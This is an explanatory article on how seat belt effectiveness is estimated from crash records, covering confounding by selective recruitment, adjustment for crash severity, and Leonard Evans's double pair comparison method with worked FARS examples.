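# Estimating seat belt effectiveness from crash data with double pair comparison

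## What seat belt effectiveness means and what crash records contain

Hardly anyone disputes that seat belts save lives, but it is harder to find out how many of the people who die unbelted would have survived with a belt on. The usual measure is *effectiveness*, the percentage by which deaths would fall if a group of occupants all changed from unbelted to belted and nothing else changed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates it at 45% for the front seats of passenger cars and 60% for the front seats of light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans).

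Researchers can't observe the same crash both with and without a seat belt, so they use statistics to estimate figures like these from records of real crashes. One influential method, double pair comparison, relies on comparing people who sat in the same car. The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans published it in 1986.

### What a belt does in a crash

Suppose a car hits a solid barrier head-on at 30 mph. Its front crumples, and the cabin takes about 150 milliseconds to stop. An unbelted driver keeps moving at close to 30 mph until hitting something, typically the steering wheel or instrument panel, about 120 milliseconds after the car touches the barrier. By then the cabin is nearly stationary. In *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* (1991), a chapter of the book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, Evans compares the speed of this "second collision" to that of an object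 dropped from a four-storey building. Bracing with the arms helps little in either case.

A lap and shoulder belt ties the body to the cabin early, so the driver spends much of those 150 milliseconds slowing down with the car. Engineers call this ride-down. Spreading the same change in speed over a longer time reduces the forces on the body.

Seat belts also keep people inside the vehicle. Evans and a colleague estimated that an ejected driver is 3.82 times as likely to die as a driver who stays inside in the same crash, and 25.27% of the unbelted drivers who died had been ejected. If they had all stayed inside and faced the same risk as other drivers who did, (1 − 1/3.82) × 25.27% = 18.7% of the unbelted drivers' deaths would have been prevented. Evans put the belt's total effectiveness for drivers at about 42%, so preventing ejection accounts for nearly half of it. In the fatal crashes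 of 2023, 25% of unrestrained occupants were completely ejected, compared with 1% of restrained occupants, according to NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

Belts can do little in some crashes. Kahane (2015) notes in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a review of NHTSA's evaluations, that belts cannot always stop the head from hitting the interior in an oblique impact. They also work less well when the crash damages the cabin, as often happens when the vehicle is struck on the occupant's side. The older lap-only belt cut deaths in the outboard rear seats of cars by 32% over all crashes, but the reduction was 76% in rollovers, 39% in side impacts and zero in frontal crashes, where abdominal injuries from the belt cancelled out its benefits.

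### Three quantities called effectiveness

It helps to start from *relative risk*, the risk of death with a belt divided by the risk without one. If R is the relative risk, effectiveness is

E = 100 × (1 − R)

so a relative risk of 0.55 means an effectiveness of 45%. Of every 100 unbelted people who died, 55 would still have died with the belt on. The other 45 would not have walked away unhurt, or not all of them. Many would have joined the count of serious injuries, and Evans points out that a device which prevents deaths adds a little to the injury totals in this way, though it prevents far more injuries than it adds.

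Evans separates three quantities that people tend to run together.

*Severity-specific effectiveness* is the reduction in deaths among crashes of one particular severity. Crash severity means how violent the crash is for the people inside, and a common measure of it is delta-v, the change in the car's speed during the crash. (In the barrier example delta-v is perhaps 35 mph, a little more than the car's original speed, because the car bounces back.) Writing s for severity,

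e(s) = 100 × [1 − (probability that a belted driver dies at s) / (probability that an unbelted driver dies at s)]

Assume that the belt lowers the risk of death at every severity where that is possible. In the mildest crashes nobody dies, belted or not, so e(s) is undefined. In slightly more severe crashes, a few unbelted drivers die but every belted driver survives, so e(s) is 100%. As severity increases further, belted drivers start to die too and e(s) falls. Once a crash is severe enough to kill every unbelted driver, e(s) equals the share of belted drivers who survive. In crashes that kill everybody, e(s) is 0%.

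Evans cites roughly matching data from B. J. Campbell's 1987 study of North Carolina crashes, in which police officers rated each crash on a ten-step scale by comparing the damage with photographs. Effectiveness fell from a nominal 100% at low levels to 36% at the highest. These data are weaker support than they seem because Evans suspects that some unbelted survivors were recorded as belted, more often in milder crashes. Such errors alone would produce part of the fall.

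*When-used effectiveness* is what people usually mean by "effectiveness", and it is what the word means here when used alone. It covers all traffic crashes and is in effect an average of e(s), with each severity weighted by the deaths that would occur at that severity if everybody were unbelted. The same belt can therefore have different effectiveness on different roads. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

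| Severity of crash | e(s) | Road A: deaths unbelted | Road A: deaths belted | Road B: deaths unbelted | Road B: deaths belted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 100% | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 50% | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Extreme | 0% | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| All | | 100 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

The same belt is 50% effective on road A and 30% effective on road B because the two roads have different mixes of crashes. Any single figure, including the official 45%, also depends on the mix of crashes.

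*Field effectiveness* is the percentage reduction in deaths across a whole population at its actual rate of belt use. If wearers and non-wearers had equally dangerous crashes, it would equal the wearing rate times when-used effectiveness. On that assumption, a belt that is 45% effective when used would have cut deaths by about 5% in 1979–82, when about 11% of American drivers wore belts, and would cut them by 41% at today's rate of just over 91%. The product overstates the reduction because people who don't wear belts have more than their share of severe crashes.

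### What the records hold

Most of the evidence comes from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of fatal US crashes kept since 1975. It includes crashes that involved a motor vehicle on a public road and killed someone within 30 days. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives about 6.18 million police-reported crashes for 2024, of which 36,297, or roughly one in 170, were fatal. Those fatal crashes killed 39,254 people.

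FARS analysts fill in the database from police reports and similar documents, so the accuracy of its belt use data depends on those reports. When someone has died at the scene, the officer can often see whether the belt was on. Survivors may have left the vehicle by the time the police arrive, so the officer relies largely on what they say, and some may say they wore a belt when they did not. Belt use is missing from the records of 11% of the vehicle occupants killed in 2023.

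The entry "belted" can also be vague. Before the 1974 model year, many American cars had separate lap and shoulder belts in front, and drivers fastened one, the other or both. Some records list belt systems that the car never had. Evans therefore discarded cars older than model year 1974, when US rules began to require a single combined lap and shoulder belt in the outboard front seats, and treated any belt recorded in the newer cars as that combined belt. Discarding the older cars made the sample much smaller.

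FARS mostly lacks a usable measure of crash severity. Travel speed is generally unknown. FARS does record how badly the vehicle deformed, but nearly all the vehicles in Evans's data were rated "severe", as one would expect in a file of fatal crashes.

To measure crash severity, researchers use federal samples of investigated crashes. These samples are drawn from police-reported crashes, fatal or not, in which at least one vehicle had to be towed away. Trained investigators examine the vehicles and estimate delta-v from the damage. The National Crash Severity Study did this in seven areas from 1977 to 1979, and the National Automotive Sampling System followed in 1979. The current version is the Crash Investigation Sampling System, one of three field investigation programmes that NHTSA (2025) lists in its coding manual.

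Such samples have a good measure of crash severity but few deaths. *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants* (Kahane, 2000) gives the far larger number of deaths in FARS as a main attraction of double pair comparison, which can use FARS directly even though FARS lacks a good measure of severity.

### Why there is no experiment to settle it

A randomised trial, the standard method in medicine, would assign people by chance to wear a seat belt or not. The unbelted group would have to give up a protection that already has strong evidence behind it. They would also have to break the law in every state except New Hampshire, which has no belt law for adults.

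Even a trial that overcame those objections would provide very little information. In 2024, about 1.05 car occupants died for every 100 million miles that passenger cars travelled. A trial of 100,000 cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would cover a billion miles and record around ten deaths a year across both groups, far too few to distinguish an effectiveness of 45% from one of 30%.

Crash tests are randomised in a sense, since engineers can run the same crash with and without the belt. But each test measures effectiveness only at the severity the engineers chose, and because tests are expensive, they tend to choose severities for which the device was designed. This gives one point, or a few, on the e(s) curve. Estimating when-used effectiveness also requires the mix of crashes on real roads, which includes many too extreme for any belt to help and some that no laboratory reproduces.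 Evans mentions cars dragged along railway tracks and foreign objects entering the cabin.

Huelke and colleagues reviewed the deaths of 101 front-seat occupants in 1979 and judged that about half could not have been prevented by any restraint then available. The sample is small and the result depends on judgement, but if it is roughly right, an effectiveness estimate much above 50% for all fatal crashes would be suspect. Evans thinks that reasoning from laboratory tests helps explain a history of disappointing results once devices were in use on the road.

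### The official figures

NHTSA's 45% estimate for cars dates from 1984. According to Kahane, the agency had earlier used 60%, and other published estimates were even higher, all from fairly simple comparisons of death rates among belted and unbelted occupants. When analysts adjusted for belted people having milder crashes, their estimates fell to between 39% and 49%, and the agency settled on 45%, with a range of 40% to 50%. In 1986, Evans estimated 41% using double pair comparison.

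The 60% estimate for light trucks dates from 1989, when an analysis produced 69% and the agency lowered it because it believed misreported belt use had inflated the result. Kahane's 2000 study corrected for misreporting in the 1986–99 records and again arrived at 45% for cars and 60% for light trucks. The agency's website gives these numbers today, so the agency still applies an estimate first based on cars and crashes of the 1970s and early 1980s to the present fleet.

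The wearing rate is much more recent. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), 91.3% of front-seat occupants were wearing a belt in June 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.2% to 93.0%, nearly the same as the 91.2% a year earlier. The rate for pickup occupants was well below the rest, at 85.6%. The agency sends trained observers to a random sample of roads, 1,624 sites in 2025, to look into passing vehicles and note whether a shoulder belt crosses the front of the body. The observers don't stop or question anyone, which avoids the problems with self-reports, but they work only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. and count only the front seats.

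NHTSA also publishes numbers of lives saved, such as 14,955 for 2017, which it calculates from the effectiveness estimate. Kahane gives an example in a conference paper on the same evaluations. If belts are 42% effective in a certain kind of frontal crash and 510 belted drivers died in such crashes, then 510 / 0.58 = 879 would have died unbelted, and the belts saved 369 people. None of the 369 appears in FARS as a death. If the 42% is too high, so is the 369, so lives-saved totals cannot be used as evidence that the effectiveness estimate is right.

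Comparing the belt-wearing rate on the road with the rate among people killed overstates belt effectiveness. In 2024, 91.2% of front-seat occupants on the road in daytime wore belts, but only 60.3% of those killed in daytime did. Deaths per wearer are then proportional to 60.3 / 91.2 = 0.66 and deaths per non-wearer to 39.7 / 8.8 = 4.51, which gives a relative risk of 0.15 and an effectiveness of 85%, nearly double the official figure. Evans calls calculations of this type, some of which had reached 90%, "grossly in error" because they attribute to the belt the effects of every other difference between people who wear one and people who do not.

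## How people who buckle up differ from people who do not

In 1982 the researchers O'Day and Flora asked how people who wear restraints differ from people who don't, apart from the restraint. They answered "Nearly everything", which Evans quotes with approval in *Traffic Safety and the Driver*. Statisticians call the resulting problem *confounding*, a false or distorted effect that arises because users and non-users differ in something else that affects the outcome. In the belt data, the main difference is that users drive more carefully, which nearly always makes belts look more effective than they are.

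Evans calls this pattern *selective recruitment*, meaning that safer drivers take up belts first. Suppose every driver in a country were ranked from most to least willing to wear a belt. Belt use could range from almost nobody, under a heavy tax on wearing one, to almost everybody, under a harsh enough penalty for not wearing one. As the pressure to wear belts rises, each new group of wearers has a higher crash rate than the group before, so at any level of use, the people who wear belts are safer drivers than the people who don't.

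Simple estimates overstate seat belt effectiveness because wearers crash less often and have milder crashes. In the invented figures below, the belt's true effectiveness is 45%.

| | Wearers | Non-wearers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Crashes | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Risk of death per crash without a belt | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Deaths if nobody wore a belt | 100 | 182 |
| Actual deaths | 55 | 182 |

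Comparing deaths per person gives an estimated effectiveness of 1 − 55/182, or about 70%. Comparing deaths per crash removes the difference in how often the two groups crash, but still gives 1 − 0.55/1.4, or about 61%, because it doesn't remove the difference in how violent their crashes were.

The early published estimates roughly fit this pattern. The figures near 90% contain both errors because they compare the dead with everybody on the road. NHTSA's 60%, from a 1976 review of effectiveness studies, belongs with the simple comparisons of deaths per 100 occupants that Kahane describes. Those comparisons include only people who were in crashes, which removes the error from different crash rates but not the error from different crash severities.

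Selective recruitment refers to differences between people who wear belts and people who do not. It is separate from risk compensation, in which wearing a belt changes how a person drives, for instance by making them feel safe enough to speed. Belt wearers tend to be more careful drivers, so comparing them with non-wearers confounds the effect of the belt with the effect of careful driving. A man who drinks, speeds and never buckles up does not become a careful driver when a police officer makes him fasten his belt. If the belt led him to drive faster, that would be a real effect on the death toll, but it would not count in the belt's effectiveness, which by definition holds everything else fixed, including behaviour.

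### How much more often unbelted drivers crash

In 1987 Evans compiled seven estimates of how often unbelted drivers get into trouble compared with belted ones. They appear in *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), the chapter after the one on effectiveness in the same book.

| Type of event | Source | Unbelted rate ÷ belted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driver killed | FARS | 1.57 |
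| Crash that killed a pedestrian | FARS | 1.57 |
| Crash that killed a motorcyclist | FARS | 1.37 |
| Police-reported crash | Michigan, headway study | 1.32 |
| Police-reported crash | Michigan, speed study | 1.28 |
| Traffic violation | Michigan, headway study | 1.86 |
| Traffic violation | Michigan, speed study | 1.73 |

The mean is 1.53, so on this evidence unbelted drivers were 53% more likely to be involved.

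For the first row, Evans needed the number of belted deaths expected if wearers and non-wearers were equally likely to crash. About 14% of drivers wore belts at the time. If belts are 42% effective, there should be 0.14 × 0.58 belted deaths for every 0.86 unbelted ones, or 9.4 per 100 unbelted. In the FARS records for 1975–83, police had coded 5.59% of the drivers killed in daytime as belted, or 5.9 per 100 unbelted. Dividing 9.4 by 5.9 gives about 1.6, close to Evans's figure. Because this estimate takes the belt's effectiveness as an input, it cannot be used to check that effectiveness.

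The rows for pedestrians and motorcyclists avoid that problem. A driver's belt doesn't protect the person the car hits, so if unbelted drivers are overrepresented in these crashes, the reason must be how, when or where they drive. On roads where 14% of drivers wear belts, a ratio of 1.57 means that only about 9% of the drivers who killed a pedestrian were belted. Most of these drivers survived, so the records of their belt use rely partly on what they reported. If some falsely said they were belted, the true ratio is higher.

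The Michigan estimates take belt use from photographs rather than crash reports. Researchers photographed approaching cars on ordinary roads, noted whether each driver was wearing a belt, and measured either the gap to the car in front (the headway study) or the car's speed. The Michigan Department of State used the licence plate to identify the car's registered owner and supplied the owner's driving record, including crashes and violations. Because the owner isn't always the driver, the researchers discarded cases in which the photographed driver's age or sex didn't match the record, and assumed that the owner was driving in the rest.

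Some wrong matches must have got through, for example when one brother was driving another's car. A single photograph also can't distinguish people who always wear a belt from people who happened to be wearing one that day. Both errors pull the ratio towards 1, so the true difference between habitual wearers and habitual non-wearers was probably larger. Mileage could have the opposite effect, because the ratios are based on events per driver, not per mile. If unbelted drivers drove more miles, some of their extra crashes came from that.

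Evans cites a North Carolina survey as giving essentially the same ratio. In the summer of 1987, researchers handed out mail-back questionnaires to drivers at 72 sites, using one colour for belted drivers and another for unbelted drivers. Respondents gave their names and details, ostensibly for a chance to win a $500 prize, and the researchers used this information to look up their driving records. The unbelted drivers had higher rates of crashes and violations.

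The seven ratios fall into two groups, which Evans noticed only after publishing them. The three lowest, from 1.28 to 1.37, come from events that typically involve two vehicles, and the other four, from 1.57 to 1.86, come from events that more often involve a single vehicle. This makes sense because a careful driver can avoid running off the road but has less control over being hit by somebody else, so two-vehicle crashes include some careful drivers hit by careless ones.

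It also makes the average of 1.53 somewhat uncertain. Two of the seven ratios are for traffic violations rather than crashes, and without them the mean is 1.42. For deaths, however, the more relevant ratio is the one for crashes violent enough to kill, which the evidence suggests is about 1.57.

The ratio should also grow as belts become common, because the remaining non-wearers are the most reluctant and the most dangerous. The comparison of 2024 daytime figures, which gave an effectiveness of 85%, allows a rough check. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks, non-wearers must now get into potentially fatal crashes roughly three to four times as often as wearers. That estimate depends on the official effectiveness figures and on police having recorded belt use correctly, but its direction fits Evans's argument. Britain's remaining non-wearers are similar. More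 than 90% of people in front seats there have worn belts since a 1983 law, and *Who doesn't wear seat belts*, an analysis from 25 years later, found that those who still didn't were mainly young men, who made up most of the unbelted people killed or seriously injured.

### Who was unbelted in the worst crashes

In *Belt Use in Serious Impacts Estimated From Fatality Data*, the NHTSA analyst Susan Partyka (1989) estimated how many US car drivers were wearing belts in crashes that would have killed them without one. She started with 26,784 drivers killed in 1987 and 1988 whose belt use the police had recorded, 6,191 of them belted. Assuming belts were 45% effective at preventing death, she added an estimated 5,065 drivers whom belts had saved. Of the resulting 31,849 drivers, 35% were wearing a belt.

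Belt use varied widely around the overall rate of 35%. It was 47% among drivers going at least 10 mph below the speed limit and 19% among those going at least 20 mph above it. Drivers known to be sober had a rate of 46%, compared with 19% for those who had been drinking. Belt use was highest just before noon, at 49%, and lowest just after midnight, at 22%. Women's rate was 12 percentage points higher than men's at any age, and the rate rose about 4 points with each ten years of age. A bad driving record mattered less than drinking. Sober drivers with two or three previous crashes had a rate of 38%, twice that of drivers who had been drinking.

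These differences affect the estimates in different directions. Speed and alcohol make unbelted drivers more likely to die, regardless of the belt's effect. But unbelted drivers are also younger, which makes them less likely to die because younger people can survive injuries that kill older people.

### Belted people have milder crashes

The other source of inflation, the difference in severity, is harder to demonstrate because it requires a good measure of each crash's severity. In *Safety-belt effectiveness* (1996), Evans used delta-v from the federal sample of investigated crashes, along with police-reported data that had a cruder severity scale. In both data sets, drivers were less likely to be belted in more severe crashes.

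In the federal data, belts appeared 60% effective against injury when the calculation ignored crash severity and 40% effective when it took severity into account. The corresponding relative risks were 0.40 and 0.60, so the milder crashes of belted drivers had made belts appear to cut the risk by a further third. Evans made this comparison for deaths and for injuries in each of two data sets, and found that ignoring severity caused a large upward bias. The corrected results agreed with the 42% effectiveness for drivers that double pair comparison had given.

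Evans had been more doubtful about this sort of evidence a few years earlier. In Campbell's North Carolina data, the share of drivers recorded as belted fell at every step of the ten-step severity scale, from 11.1% in the mildest crashes to 6.5% in the worst. For front passengers it fell from 8.2% to 3.7%. In *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, Evans saw no reason to think declines of this size were real and attributed them to false reports of belt use.

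Real differences in crash severity and false reports of belt use probably both play a part. A trained investigator with a delta-v estimate measures severity better than a police officer with a set of photographs, but in low-severity crashes both rely mainly on the driver's own statement about belt use, as NHTSA points out. Some of the slope in the 1996 data may therefore also come from false reporting. The distinction matters because adjusting for severity corrects for real differences between the crashes, but not for people recorded in the wrong belt-use group at the same severity.

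### Adjusting for measured severity

The obvious remedy is to compare belted and unbelted people in similar crashes. The Highway Safety Research Center at the University of North Carolina tried this in 1976 with cars of model years 1973 to 1975. When the researchers controlled for crash configuration, damage severity, vehicle weight and occupant age, their estimates of seat belt effectiveness fell.

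The adjustment behind NHTSA's official figure dates from January 1984. Partyka (1988), in *Papers on Adult Seat Belts*, reprints it. She combined several federal samples of towaway crashes from 1977 to 1983, which gave 34,077 front-seat occupants with known belt use, and weighted them because the samples deliberately included too many serious crashes. After weighting, 1,224 of 113,833 unbelted occupants had died (1.08%), and 32 of the 7,389 who wore a lap and shoulder belt (0.43%). The simple comparison therefore gives

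1 − 0.43/1.08 = 60%

which is the agency's old figure again.

She then sorted the crashes by which part of the car was hit (front, side, back, top or underside) and how deep the damage was. Within each category, she scaled the number of unbelted occupants up or down to match the number of belted ones. For example, unbelted people in crashes with deep damage counted for less, because few belted people had been in such crashes. This lowered the unbelted group's death rate from 1.08% to 0.91% and the estimated effectiveness to 52%.

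That 52% is the answer for the crashes that wearers were having at the time. The same data could be scaled to other mixes of crashes, and Partyka did two more versions:

| Crashes used as the standard | Question it answers | Effectiveness against death |
|---|---|---|
| None (unadjusted) | | 60% |
| Those of wearers | How useful are belts to the people who now wear them? | 52% |
| Those of everybody | How useful would belts be if everybody wore them? | 39% |
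| Those of non-wearers | How useful would belts be to the people who don't? | 38% |

The last two figures are almost identical because about nine in ten occupants were unbelted, so most of the crashes overall were those of non-wearers. Both figures are below 52% because belts are less effective in the most violent crashes, and non-wearers have more of those. The 39% figure is the relevant one for a country considering a belt law.

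The agency arrived at 45% from adjusted estimates that ranged from 39% to 49%. Kahane credits this range to Partyka's paper and Kahane's own addendum, and the agency applied Partyka's method to a larger set of data. Kahane adds that the range would be substantially wider with sampling error included. This is plausible, because with 32 belted deaths in the weighted data, chance alone could move the estimate by ten points or more either way.

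### What adjustment leaves behind

Analysts can adjust only for differences that were recorded. Even after Partyka matched the damage, the belted and unbelted groups differed. Average delta-v was 17.3 km/h for people wearing lap and shoulder belts and 18.5 km/h for the unbelted, so the belted group's crashes were still slightly less severe. But the belted were also about two and a half years older and their cars were some 220 pounds lighter, both of which put them at more risk. Partyka thought these differences at least partly cancelled out. That may be right, but we can't tell from the averages, and there was no reason to expect the differences to cancel.

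Partyka advised against adjusting for delta-v, a measure of crash severity, because investigators could not calculate it for certain kinds of crash, such as rollovers and sideswipes. The estimated effectiveness of belts against death was 21% in crashes with a known delta-v and 65% in those without one. An analyst who kept only the crashes with a known delta-v would therefore exclude those in which belts are most effective. Any estimate based on delta-v faces this difficulty, including the one Evans published in 1996.

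The estimate also depends on how crash severity is measured. For drivers in frontal crashes, Partyka later compared two adjustments on the same data, from the National Crash Severity Study. Unadjusted effectiveness against serious injury was 51%. Adjusting for the extent of the damage lowered it to 34%, while adjusting for delta-v lowered it only to 43%. For moderate injury, both adjustments lowered it from 56% to 43%. She took some comfort that the results stayed within the range of the agency's earlier estimates, but nine points is a sizable gap between two reasonable measures of crash severity. In her 1984 paper she had already concluded that there was "no definitive adjustment process", because nobody fully understood how crash force, intrusion, ejection, the space around the occupant and personal frailty combine to kill people.

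Campbell's study shows how far off an adjusted estimate can be. It compared drivers in crashes of the same rated severity, which ought to remove most of the problem, yet it estimated effectiveness for drivers at 65%, against 42% from Evans's double pair comparison. Evans attributed most of the gap to false reports of belt use, but a damage scale would also miss other possible causes, such as drinking. Drinkers are less likely to be belted and, in Evans's view, more likely to die in a crash of the same severity, so comparing equally damaged cars would still attribute some of the benefit of being sober to the belt.

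Researchers could also adjust for alcohol where the police recorded it, then for age and the weight of the car. But there is no obvious point at which to stop, and each added factor leaves fewer crashes with complete records. Double pair comparison doesn't require adjusting for anything that two people in the same car have in common, including the crash itself.

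## How double pair comparison works

In an invented set of 2,000 crashes, each car carries a driver and one front passenger. Half the drivers wear belts, and none of the passengers do. An unbelted person in either seat has a 2% chance of dying in a mild crash and a 40% chance in a severe one. A belt halves both risks, so its true effectiveness is 50%. The belted drivers are also more careful, so only 100 of their 1,000 crashes are severe, compared with 500 of the 1,000 crashes involving unbelted drivers.

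| | Unbelted drivers | Belted drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild crashes | 500 | 900 |
| Severe crashes | 500 | 100 |
| Drivers killed | 500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.40 = 210 | 900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.20 = 29 |
| Passengers killed | 500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.40 = 210 | 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.40 = 58 |

Comparing the drivers alone gives an effectiveness of 1 − 29/210 = 86%, which is too high. No passenger wore a belt, yet 210 died beside unbelted drivers and only 58 beside belted ones, entirely because the belted drivers had milder crashes. Unbelted drivers and their passengers died in equal numbers, so about 58 of the belted drivers would have died without their belts. 29 actually died, so the estimated effectiveness is 1 − 29/58 = 50%.

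Evans calls the person whose belt the analyst wants to evaluate the *subject occupant*. The other person, whose deaths indicate how severe the crashes were, is the *control occupant*. Here the drivers are the subjects and the passengers are the controls, but an analyst can also swap the roles.

If the passenger seat is instead 20% more dangerous than the driver's seat, with risks of 2.4% and 48%, an average of 69.6 passengers die beside the belted drivers. The ratio of driver to passenger deaths is then 29/69.6 = 0.42, which would put the belt's effectiveness at 58%. But part of the drivers' advantage now comes from their seat. In the cars with unbelted drivers, 210 drivers and 252 passengers die, a ratio of 0.83 that is unrelated to belts. Dividing 0.42 by 0.83 removes the effect of the seat and gives 0.5, which is again the right answer. The method takes its name from this use of two driver–passenger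 pairs.

The calculation therefore needs four counts of deaths:

- A: belted drivers
- B: passengers of belted drivers
- C: unbelted drivers
- D: passengers of unbelted drivers

Effectiveness = 100 × [1 − (A/B) / (C/D)]

The quotient (A/B) / (C/D) is the relative risk, R.

The formula uses only deaths, so it works with FARS, which leaves out crashes that everybody survived. Those crashes would add nothing to any of the four counts. A car in which one of the two people died adds one to that person's count, and a car in which both died adds one to the driver's count and one to the passenger's.

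Double pair comparison can't use data on drivers travelling alone, as Evans (2001) explains in *Age and Fatality Risk from Similar Severity Impacts*. The most common fatal crash in the United States involves one vehicle carrying only its driver. FARS records such a crash only if the driver died, so the death rate in the file is 100% for these drivers, whether or not they wore belts.

### Why severity cancels out

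Real crashes vary continuously in severity, so the derivation replaces the sums in the example with integrals. Let s be the severity of a crash, and define:

- N₁(s): the number of crashes at severity s in cars with a belted driver
- N₀(s): the number of crashes at severity s in cars with an unbelted driver
- p(s): the probability that an unbelted driver dies in a crash of severity s

All the passengers are again unbelted. Careful drivers wear belts more often, so N₁ is concentrated at lower severities than N₀.

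Assume that the belt multiplies a driver's risk by R, and that sitting in the passenger seat multiplies an unbelted person's risk by k. Adding up the deaths over all severities gives

A = ∫ N₁(s) R p(s) ds = R ∫ N₁(s) p(s) ds

B = ∫ N₁(s) k p(s) ds = k ∫ N₁(s) p(s) ds

C = ∫ N₀(s) p(s) ds

D = ∫ N₀(s) k p(s) ds = k ∫ N₀(s) p(s) ds

A and B contain the same integral, so it disappears when one is divided by the other, leaving A/B = R/k. In the same way, C/D = 1/k. Dividing the first ratio by the second removes k as well:

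(A/B) / (C/D) = (R/k) / (1/k) = R

The result doesn't depend on N₁ or N₀. If belted drivers had half as many crashes, or only mild ones, A and B would shrink in the same proportion. The analyst also doesn't need to know p(s), how deadly a crash of severity s is. The cancellation is exact only if R and k are the same at every severity, which isn't quite true of real belts.

The derivation doesn't require measuring s. The variable can stand for everything the two people in the car share, including the object they hit, the weight of the car and the time the ambulance took, so it doesn't have to be delta-v.

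Characteristics that the two people don't share, such as age, can still cause errors. If belted drivers tended to carry older passengers than unbelted drivers did, B would be too large, because older people are more likely to die in the same crash. A/B would then be too small, and the belt would look more effective than it is. Analysts deal with this by matching the controls. They calculate the ratios separately for each group of passengers, such as males aged 16 to 24, so that belted and unbelted drivers are compared with the same kind of passenger.

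Evans considers it essential to match controls on their own belt use when estimating the effect of the subject's belt. People in the same car tend to make the same choice about belts, so a belted driver's passenger is more likely to be belted and therefore to survive. Mixing belted and unbelted controls makes B too small and the belt look less effective than it is.

### The counts for 1977–85

Kahane works through a full example using FARS data on 30,665 cars of model years 1975 to 1986 that crashed between 1977 and 1985. Each car had a driver and a right-front passenger, both aged 14 to 97 with known belt use, and at least one of the two died.

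| Who wore a belt | Only driver died | Only passenger died | Both died | All driver deaths | All passenger deaths | Driver deaths ÷ passenger deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,186 | 11,469 | 5,317 | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Passenger only | 300 | 152 | 74 | 374 | 226 | 1.655 |
| Driver only | 186 | 487 | 102 | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |
| Both | 497 | 653 | 242 | 739 | 895 | 0.826 |

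In 91% of the cars, neither the driver nor the front passenger wore a belt, and in those cars drivers and passengers died about equally often. Passengers died about twice as often as drivers when only the driver was belted, and drivers died 1.655 times as often as passengers when only the passenger was belted.

The four ratios give two estimates for the driver's belt and two for the passenger's. For the passenger's belt, the passenger is the subject, so each ratio is inverted, which gives the same result as dividing the original ratios in the order shown.

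| Whose belt | Control occupant | Calculation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | Unbelted passenger | 1 − 0.489/0.983 | 50.3% |
| Driver's | Belted passenger | 1 − 0.826/1.655 | 50.1% |
| Passenger's | Unbelted driver | 1 − 0.983/1.655 | 40.6% |
| Passenger's | Belted driver | 1 − 0.489/0.826 | 40.8% |

The same counts show why controls must be matched on belt use. Pooling belted and unbelted passengers gives 1,027 belted drivers killed against 1,484 passengers (a ratio of 0.692), and 16,877 unbelted drivers killed against 17,012 passengers (0.992). The apparent effectiveness of the driver's belt is then 1 − 0.692/0.992 = 30%, instead of 50%. About two thirds of the belted drivers had belted passengers, whose belts prevented many deaths, so the passenger death count understated how severe the belted drivers' crashes were.

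Kahane considers it important that the two control groups, belted and unbelted passengers, gave nearly the same final estimate of effectiveness. These groups are different sorts of people, with very different chances of surviving the same crash, and they were probably in different mixes of crashes too. The ratio for belted drivers was 0.489 with one control group and 0.826 with the other. If some feature of the passengers had affected the result, the two final estimates would probably have differed, so their agreement suggests that the effect of the choice of control canceled out.

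The agreement between the driver estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Kahane notes that the passenger estimates also agree with each other, but this is the same check repeated. The two driver estimates are equal if and only if 0.983 × 0.826 equals 0.489 × 1.655, and the same condition makes the two passenger estimates equal. These products are 0.812 and 0.809.

A gap as small as 0.2 points is also partly luck. By a rough calculation from the counts, the standard error of the difference between the two driver estimates is about five points, mainly because only 226 belted passengers had died beside unbelted drivers. An error that affects both control groups equally would not show up in the gap. For example, the two driver estimates differed by only about two points in the records for 1986–99, which Kahane believes considerably exaggerate the benefit of belts.

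To combine the estimates, Kahane calculated how many of these drivers would have died if none of them had worn a belt. The 16,503 + 374 deaths among unbelted drivers stay the same. The 288 belted drivers in the third row died in crashes that killed 589 unbelted passengers. Unbelted drivers die 0.983 times as often as unbelted passengers, so without belts 0.983 × 589 = 579 drivers would have died. The 739 belted drivers in the last row died in crashes that killed 895 belted passengers. Unbelted drivers die 1.655 times as often as belted passengers, so without belts 1.655 × 895 = 1,481 drivers would have died. The total is 18,937.

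If all the drivers had worn belts, the corresponding total would have been

0.489 × 16,786 + 0.826 × 226 + 288 + 739 = 9,421

which is 50.25% lower. For passengers the totals are 19,267 and 11,442, a reduction of 40.6%.

Finally, Kahane gave the driver totals three times the weight of the passenger totals, because about three times as many drivers as right-front passengers are involved in crashes overall. The weighted number of deaths falls from 3 × 18,937 + 19,267 = 76,078 to about 39,700, an effectiveness of 47.8% for the two front seats together. The weighting assumes that belts are as effective for drivers travelling alone as for drivers with a passenger.

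### Evans's estimate of 41%

Evans published the method in two papers in the June 1986 issue of *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. One set out the general method for any characteristic of an occupant that might affect survival. The other, *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* (Evans, 1986), applied it to FARS records for 1975–83. Evans later chose not to use newer records for front-seat belts because American belt laws, the first of which took effect in New York in December 1984, gave survivors a reason to claim that they had been belted.

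Kahane's example used two kinds of control, the belted and the unbelted front passenger (or driver). Evans let any other person in the car serve as a control, including people in the back and in the middle seats. Evans also divided subjects and controls into three age groups and separated the controls by belt use. Each usable combination produced an estimate of effectiveness, for 46 in all.

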